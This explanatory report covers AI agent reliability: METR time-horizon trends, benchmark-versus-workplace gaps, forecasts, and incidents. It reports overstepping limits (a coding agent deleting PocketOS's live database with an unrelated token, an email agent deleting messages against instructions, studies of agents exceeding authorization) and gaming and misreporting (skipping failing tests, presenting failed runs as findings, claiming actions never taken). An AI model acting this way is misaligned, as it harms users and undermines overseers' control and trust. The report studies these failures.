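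METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that models did worse where tasks called for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between METR's two earlier estimates for recent years.

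The 40-hour horizon is much less certain than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than the average expert by as much as individuals typically differ. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

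At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves the estimated date of a milestone by only a little over four months. An error in the growth rate would matter more, because it adds up with every doubling. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the rate. METR's published data can't rule this out.

### From 50% to 99%

METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a broken grader, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to look similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

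Some evidence supports that expectation. When METR compared different ways of fitting the curve, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same β, which makes horizons at all success rates grow at the same pace. But that comparison, too, is weak evidence about success rates for which METR has hardly any data.

Anyone who wants a 99% horizon now has to extend a curve, and the answer depends on which curve. The simplest follows from Ord's half-life idea of a constant failure rate, under which success decays like a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks completes a quarter of four-hour tasks and 71% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon at success rate p is

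50% horizon × ln(1/p) / ln 2,

which for 99% is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. It is the same 69 as in the earlier calculation for an agent with 99% accuracy per step.

The half-life model fits GPT-5 poorly. From a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. It also can't explain why GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, runs on the hard ones tend to fail early, so the runs that last longer are mostly on easier tasks. The average failure rate then falls as a task goes on. Ord accepted this pattern when he withdrew the half-life idea.

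METR's own type of curve, fitted to GPT-5's two figures, puts the 99% horizon at 1/280 of the 50% horizon. A third type, the Weibull curve, comes from the study of how long machines and patients survive, and lets the failure rate decline over time. Fitted to the same two figures, it puts the 99% horizon at about 1/575 of the 50% horizon. In METR's comparison, it predicted unseen results about as well as the standard curve did.

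| Curve | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | GPT-5 in 2025 | A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours | Months until the 99% horizon reaches today's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1/69 | 2 minutes | 35 minutes | 22 |
| METR's type of curve | 1/280 | 29 seconds | 9 minutes | 29 |
| Weibull | 1/575 | 14 seconds | 4 minutes | 33 |

The last column assumes that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and that the ratio is the same for every model. Going from 1/69 to 1 takes 6.1 doublings, or 22 months, and going from 1/280 to 1 takes 8.1, or 29 months. On these assumptions, agents would finish week-long tasks like METR's 99% of the time by September 2028 or April 2029. If the horizon instead doubled every 196 days, as it did from 2019 to 2025, this would take about 3.3 or 4.4 years.

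All of these figures extend a curve well beyond its data, and a few failures on easy tasks can change them substantially. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. When METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and refitted its curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to account for failures on short tasks and could drop more steeply. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Putting both pairs of figures into METR's formula raises the implied 99% horizon from less than half a minute to about four minutes, and shortens the wait for it to catch up with the 50% horizon from about 40 months to about 25.

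Progress on short tasks may not be smooth either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but 5-hour tasks are much more difficult than 30-minute ones. The table's estimates for a current model, 4 to 35 minutes, lie almost entirely in the range where difficulty hardly rises. A slight gain in reliability could therefore move the 99% horizon across most of that range at once, after which each doubling would be harder to achieve.

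A ceiling on success would be worse. One of the curves METR tried never rises above 99.5%, because people seem to fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. An agent with a ceiling below 99% would have no 99% horizon, however much it improved on longer tasks, until it made fewer mistakes on easy ones.

The same curves can be extended to the standards Rabanser and colleagues set for unattended high-stakes work. Each additional nine of reliability takes about 12 months under a constant failure rate and about 15 months under METR's type of curve. This fits their view that each nine is about as hard to add as the last, but it makes adding nines look easier than they suggest. Agents would reach 99.999% on today's week-long tasks between 2031 and 2033. Such a date deserves little weight, because METR's 228 tasks couldn't distinguish an agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts from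 one that fails once in 100,000.

### What happens on real research tasks

Two companies have published figures for how well their agents do work delegated by their own researchers, and these are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how its researchers use coding agents. Its main result, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

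Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's data and similar data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimated the 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

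Naam estimated his benchmark figures rather than taking them from METR's measurements. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, and the relation between ECI scores and METR's horizons for earlier models. This adds a second extrapolation to the first. His 26.7 hours at 80% is also well beyond the 16 hours where METR's older tasks stopped being reliable, so the ratio could be far off even if the companies' figures are exact.

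The two kinds of task also differ, as METR has long acknowledged. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The human times also differ, because METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code. If a job takes the newcomer two hours and the researcher 30 minutes, an agent that completes it has done a two-hour task in METR's figures but a half-hour task in the other set.

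Naam's critics also objected that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, which could matter a lot at an 80% success rate. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, perhaps because the data they need doesn't exist, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve fitted to GPT-5, that would make the measured 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter. If 20% were impossible, even a flawless agent would only just reach 80%.

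But the objection explains much less of the gap at 50%, where the same 15% would shorten the horizon by only about a third. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests that OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is around two or three hours. METR's update gives a working week for the best models, which is more than ten times as long. Some of that difference may come from comparing different models, but a large gap probably remains between tasks built for a test and tasks that come up at work. The internal figures are the better guide for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent's results, because their tasks will also be messy and occasionally impossible. However, an agent does no harm when it reports that an impossible task is impossible, and a success rate alone doesn't separate those reports from wrong results.

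The low figures are compatible with OpenAI's more confident statements. In its earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that people direct and that can take on well-defined tasks, some of them long enough to keep an experienced researcher busy for several days. Such a system can be useful even if it fails many of these tasks, provided that somebody checks its work.

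How much the gap matters depends mostly on whether it is growing. If internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real research work about 18 months behind the benchmarks, and a 41-fold gap about 19 months. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, the dates in the previous table are much too early for ordinary work.

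The record covers only four months, and the tasks changed during the year. OpenAI's September report describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex work as the agents improved. If people give better agents harder jobs, the success rate on delegated tasks of a given length can stay flat even as the agents improve. A company could separate the effect of better agents from that of harder tasks by giving each new model the same sample of real tasks. Critics have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but Naam couldn't check this because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

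### Forecasts with dates

Forecasts based on the horizon trend have erred in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March she judged this much too conservative, and METR's November figure of a working week is already at the upper end of her range. But *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, put the 80% horizon too high. A commenter in tdo's discussion thread pointed out that the scenario's accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, had an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

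The AI Futures Project has since moved its main forecast away from the horizon trend. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

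What changed their minds most was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. They then projected the milestone in several ways:

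- Extending the recent pace of improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that are automated gives late 2027.
- Extending how much more productive staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028, although people may overstate this.
- Their own model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

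These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since most start from evidence about the same company in the same few months. METR writes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model, from less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. They concluded that the model was wrong and explored possible causes of the error. METR's estimate could also be too high.

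In its September report, OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is close to these dates, but that researcher would work under human supervision.

Lifland and colleagues also forecast a much broader milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work and outperform top experts at virtually every task. They put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

A superhuman AI researcher could arrive well before that, because it has to master only one occupation, in which a failed experiment wastes computing time and the failure is usually obvious. White-collar work as a whole includes occupations where mistakes are discovered years later or clients want to deal with a person. A company could also prefer AI researchers that are often wrong, if they are fast enough to repeat and test their work. So the arrival of such a researcher wouldn't show that an agent's individual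 results are dependable.

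## Office and research work that no program can check

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried three times in 2026 to have AI do its staff's work. In February, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave models some of his tasks, and they failed all of them (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch ran a larger test in October and another in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November test, in which those two models and four others attempted real Epoch tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

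### What falling short looked like

Models fell short in the October round, in which Epoch gave six of them 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and the models had to gather background and use software much as an employee would. Epoch judged the output against a rubric, a list of the things it would look for in an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

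The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much information in its chart, while an Epoch designer with the same task made a clean, simple one.

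A model that scores 65% on a rubric may still rarely meet every item, because misses add up across items as errors do across the steps of a task. If it met each of ten items independently with probability 0.65, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. Hong and colleagues add that the models may have met mostly the easier items. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

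Much of this output is still useful to a person who can judge it. A researcher can read a list of suggested directions in a few minutes, keep one and discard the rest. Whether the agent saves her time depends on how long she spends checking and fixing its work.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. That success rate would be too low for work that nobody looks at, but people look at a chart before publishing it anyway. They would easily spot a missing label, though a wrong number behind the chart would not be obvious at a glance.

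### A failed run reported as a finding

GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that is much harder to see when it ran a pilot experiment for Epoch to evaluate other models. It set the limit on how many tokens each model could use too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A reader who has never run such an experiment would have little reason to doubt this, because models do fail on hard questions and 22% is a plausible failure rate. To find the fault, a reviewer had to know that many models use tokens for reasoning before they write an answer, so a model that hits the limit returns nothing even if it was about to answer correctly. She also needed a rough idea of how many tokens such models use to suspect that the limit was too low. Then she could check the logs to see whether the empty runs had stopped at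 the limit, and repeat them with a higher one.

Suppose that in 100 runs a model gives 60 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and the token limit cuts off the other 22. Counting the unfinished runs as failures gives a success rate of 60%, but with enough tokens the rate could be anywhere from 60% to 82%. A second model that reasons more briefly, finishes every run and gets 65 right would rank above the first, though the first might well score higher without the limit.

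A program could catch this fault by counting the runs that stopped at the limit. But somebody has to think of the fault before writing the program, and the next experiment may go wrong differently, for instance because the tested models saw the questions during training.

Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes about using AI at work, thinks the remaining weaknesses are generally becoming harder to identify. After early access to Claude Fable 5.2, he described it in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but he no longer attributes this to simple errors or invented facts.

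The simple rule for skipping review is misleading when errors are subtle. In the earlier example, the agent was wrong 2% of the time, each error cost $50,000, and a $200 review was well worth its price. Suppose the errors are now so subtle that a review costs $600 and catches only 30% of them. The review saves 0.02 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $300 on average, half its price, so the company should skip it. But the company has no more reason to trust the agent than before. Each unreviewed result carries an expected loss of $1,000, so the company should use the agent only for results worth more than that.

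### METR's tests of judgement

METR found a similar weakness in work close to its own. Its November update includes tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

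In the same summary, METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That rating is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of useful designs, unless a design can clear METR's bar, perhaps by being coherent and feasible, without being one that a researcher would want to run. If so, the models have improved a good deal in a year but still have not produced anything METR would use.

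It is hard to tell how fast agents are improving at this work. Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of their post that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Their coauthor Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In an earlier evaluation, in June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's previous evaluations. On a more open-ended research task, however, it showed poor judgement about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

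An agent can write correct code and get the statistics right but still make a wrong recommendation because it chose the wrong measure of success. For example, an agent deciding whether a company should adopt a new training method might measure how quickly a model learns, when the company cares how good the model is at the end of training.

Testing for this takes people's time as well as computing power. When METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. During ten business days of access, it also ran a few tests of its own, including a benchmark of conceptual argument and an open-ended research task that ends in a written report.

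### Why training favours work with a score

The usual explanation for this gap is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. One common version weights each attempt by the difference between its score and that average, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Nobody has to read the code to score it, so a company can repeat this for millions of attempts.

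This works well if the scores are right and arrive quickly. Newsroom America's summary lists choosing a new research direction as a case where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If it takes a year to find out whether a direction was good, each attempt yields one score after a year, and luck will have influenced it.

Scores that are consistently wrong can harm training more than scores that arrive slowly. If a grader judges attempts correctly 60% of the time and errs at random, good attempts score 0.6 on average and bad ones 0.4, so training still moves the model in the right direction, but more slowly. If the grader makes the same mistake every time, training teaches the model that mistake. A grader who knew nothing about token limits might reward the flawed pilot experiment for its striking result, which would make the next model more likely to repeat the flaw.

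Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this explanation some support. It found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily verify answers, and cautions that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. But automatic scoring does not seem to be enough by itself to speed up progress, since WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that programs also score, showed no such acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training has not focused on the benchmark's setup, in which models have no external tools. The analysis could also have missed a change because it had only about a year of earlier data.

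Agents may lack background information as well as training. Employees learn over months what their colleagues consider a good chart or a worthwhile experiment, and a talented freelancer might also fail Epoch's test on her first day. If so, agents would gain more from better background information than from further training. But Fable 5.1's crowded chart suggests that missing information isn't the whole explanation, because the model had plenty of examples to follow.

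### Whether people will have to keep checking

Many people expect reliance on agents for this kind of work to stay limited because no program can check the results. To use a result without checking it themselves, a person needs either a program that can check it or a record of how often such results are wrong. Nobody can write a program that recognises a good research plan, because nobody can fully state what makes one good. A record is expensive because an expert has to grade every entry, and the expert will still miss some faults. Training also depends on scores, which are scarce for the same reasons, so agents improve most slowly in the work where their errors are hardest to find.

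That is a good reason to expect reliance to come later here than in mathematics, but a weaker reason to expect it never to come, partly because agents' judgement seems to improve along with their other abilities. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in architecture, video, data analysis and other fields. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 has reached 15.8%. That is a sixfold rise in work that no program grades, though better software around the models probably accounts for some of it.

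A client who accepted Fable 5's work unseen would still be disappointed about five times out of six. Some of those disappointments would be easy to prevent. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' post, 45.6% of agents' earlier failures on the index were due to work below professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files. Ordinary software could reject many of the broken files, but it takes someone who knows architecture to recognize a bad floor plan.

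Companies can also train models on work that has no automatic score. One way is to write down a grading standard and have a second model apply it to thousands of drafts. Epoch's test shows that such standards are possible even for graphic design. The other way is to ask experts which of two drafts they prefer, and to train a scoring model on their choices. The scoring model gives each draft a number r, chosen so that

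chance that an expert prefers draft A to draft B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A draft that scores two points higher than another should win about 88% of comparisons. Once the scoring model predicts the experts' choices well, it can grade millions of drafts without the experts reading them.

Both methods need a grader that can recognise good work. METR's philosophy task tested this ability, and the models judged existing arguments worse than people did. A written standard can also leave out the item that matters. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment would satisfy "reports how many runs failed" but not "finds out why they failed", and a grader using the standard would catch this only if someone had thought to include the second item. An agent in training will also learn whatever earns a high score, and many of the agents in Vaid's experiments neglected the real task to satisfy a faulty test. With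 careful graders, these methods can probably improve agents a great deal, because the graders' random mistakes average out over many judgements, but faults that the graders regularly miss will remain.

The last reply is that people make mistakes too. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, while AI's economic effects remained muted. It takes this as a sign that the benchmark does not fully reflect real jobs. Epoch's own test is closer to a real job, but a score of 100% is the standard employees should meet, and their first drafts also get corrected. The best models in October were 35 points below that standard. If Epoch's staff met 90% of the items at the first attempt, the models would have been 25 points behind the staff.

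An agent that made errors only as often as a colleague would still be harder to rely on. A careful employee who is unsure about a token limit can say so, and her coworkers learn which parts of her work to check. Agents are worse at signaling when they may be wrong. On Princeton's tracker, the most accurate agent was hardly more confident when it succeeded than when it failed.

Companies rely on people for plenty of work that no program can check. A manager reads a new analyst's reports closely for some months and then less closely. She could treat an agent the same way if it wrote one kind of report often enough. By the 3/n rule, 60 acceptable reports in a row would give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the agent's reports are unacceptable. At two hours per review, that takes 120 hours, which a company could justify for a report it needs every day. But she would have to start again whenever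 the model changed, and the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Epoch's October test already had successors in November.

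## Deployed agents, their accidents and the decision to drop human review

Unlike an analyst who submits a report for review, an agent with access to a company's systems can do damage before anyone checks its work. In April 2026, a coding agent that had not been asked to delete anything deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking.

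### How PocketOS lost its database

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April, a Friday. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the events about 30 hours later:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
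2. To do that it needed an access token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions.
3. The agent sent Railway one command. The volume held the live database, and Railway's system deleted it without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
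4. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared too.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

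When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands that it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, and the reason it gives can be plausible without being the real one. The command is better evidence, and it shows that the agent used a token meant for another purpose to do something irreversible when it could have stopped and asked.

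### The failures around the model

A better model might not have sent the command, but ordinary precautions would have made it harmless. The command would have failed if the token had worked only in staging. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited in this way. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the broadest kind was the easiest to create. The Daily WTF also faults PocketOS for keeping the token in its code.

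A delay would also have helped. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Crane was contacting Railway within ten minutes, so the same delay would have been long enough. Railway has since extended it to deletions sent by programs. Separate backups would have let PocketOS restore its data that afternoon. Railway kept disaster-recovery copies elsewhere, but the old deletion method made the backups look unavailable.

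Suppose an agent makes a deletion like this once in 10,000 tasks, and losing the database costs $200,000. The average loss is then $20 per task. A model that made the mistake a tenth as often would cut that to $2, while an undo button that turned the loss into a $500 interruption would cut it to five cents without any change to the model.

People make this mistake too. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the company's production database because he thought he was working on a different server, and several of GitLab's backup methods turned out not to work. Such accidents taught companies to limit what their engineers can do, but an agent that searches a disk for access tokens will find the ones a company forgot to restrict.

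Newer models have had similar accidents. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server.

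### An instruction that dropped out

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete or archive, but "don't action until I tell you to" (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026). The agent had followed this procedure for weeks on a small test inbox.

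Yue's real inbox was too large for the model's context. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains that OpenClaw replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary when it runs out of room, and this summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent then trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, so it is unclear how many she lost for good.

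Yue called it a rookie mistake. Weeks of success on a small inbox gave her little evidence of how the agent would handle a large one, because the small inbox never triggered the summary.

Afterwards the agent saved a rule in its memory to get approval first. That may help, but the PocketOS agent also had a written rule and broke it. If Yue had given OpenClaw permission only to read her email, it could not have deleted anything, even if it forgot what she had asked.

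### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authorisation and turns them into 286 test tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the instruction did not authorise. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

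The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning, in three kinds of agent software. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 10.5% of runs and the worst, which used GLM 5.3, in 26.6%. Longer reasoning made no difference overall. Ordinary pressures in the task led agents to exceed their authority more often than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% versus 17.6% in matched pairs), perhaps because companies have trained their models to resist attacks.

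A user can't infer from a finished task that the agent stayed within bounds. Agents finished 6,327 of the runs and overstepped in 1,209 of those, or 19.1%, almost exactly the overall rate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Emily, who asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. Emily has lost nothing she wanted, so the run would pass a test for a correct answer or for harm. But the agent made a decision she had kept for herself, and next time she will have to check her mailbox as well as the list. Agents overstepped about as often when doing so caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance.

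The 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use, because every task contains a temptation that had already led some agent to overstep. The researchers also deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible. If one everyday task in 50 contained such a temptation, agents would overstep on about 0.4% of tasks, or about four times a day in an office that gave them 1,000 tasks daily. The tasks had a five-minute limit, and the count includes only forbidden actions listed in advance.

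Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped the limits of their task in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking probably helps, though agents may also ask more readily when those limits are easy to see. The simulated user always answered and refused every request outside the task, which a busy person might not do.

A study from Georgia Tech and Microsoft started from users' complaints. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 of them. They left out cases where the agent simply wasn't able to do the job. The most common complaints were:

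- running on without making progress (15.4%)
- ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%)
- departing from the agreed plan (11.5%)
- reporting actions that the agent never took (10.3%)
- using far more time or money than the task needed (9.1%)
- working outside the task (7.5%)

One user asked for failing tests to pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped.

These percentages cover only failures that people, mostly programmers, noticed and posted about. Mittal and colleagues therefore also showed 73 experienced users written examples of the failures and asked which had happened to them. Their answers were unrelated to how often each failure appeared on Reddit. Only 14 to 17 users judged each kind of failure, so the survey doesn't give precise rates either.

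Its most useful finding is that users expected the kinds of failure they rated most serious, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to notice. Many of them had only read about the failures they were rating, and those who had experienced a failure thought it less serious and easier to notice. The most common long-term remedy users proposed was changing the agent's instructions, the safeguard that failed at PocketOS and in Yue's inbox.

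### What companies allow

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys companies about whether their agents may change live systems without a person's approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents either allowed some of these changes with only automated checks or were working towards allowing them within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

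The 56% combines the 32% who already allow unreviewed changes, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes, and the 24% who are working towards allowing them.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents. Neither the July nor the August sample was random. Respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and they were different people each time. If both samples had been random and July's was a similar size, the margin of error on the change would be about 12 points either way, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain a 19-point fall. More of August's respondents had the final say on buying AI (53%, against 44% in July), but the figure that fell 19 points overall also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%.

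An earlier survey wave makes a lasting change in opinion harder to believe. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put the share at two thirds in June, among 157 companies, though it may have counted them differently. Companies rarely redesign how they approve software twice in a summer, so some of the rise and fall probably reflects which companies answered. The surveys are decent evidence that many companies are trying unreviewed changes and many others refuse to, but weak evidence of how opinion is changing.

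Companies have reason to be wary of automated checks. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test agents before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. But VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found in July that companies that had experienced such failures were the most likely to drop human review. This may be because they use more agents, which gives them more failures and more to gain from dropping review.

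### Why institutions may keep people involved

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. Organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology before they gain much from it. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because they first had to change their layout and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption of AI to be slower still where mistakes can be severe. They also expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI systems.

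Liability also gives companies a reason to keep human review. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, so they would take their complaints to PocketOS, which could then try to recover its losses from Cursor or Railway. Crane had contacted lawyers within two days. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on companies that blame the algorithm. Courts and customers may not accept that excuse, so a company that expects to be held responsible for a decision has reason to want an employee to review it. Sometimes the law requires human oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the EU's AI Act makes effective oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems.

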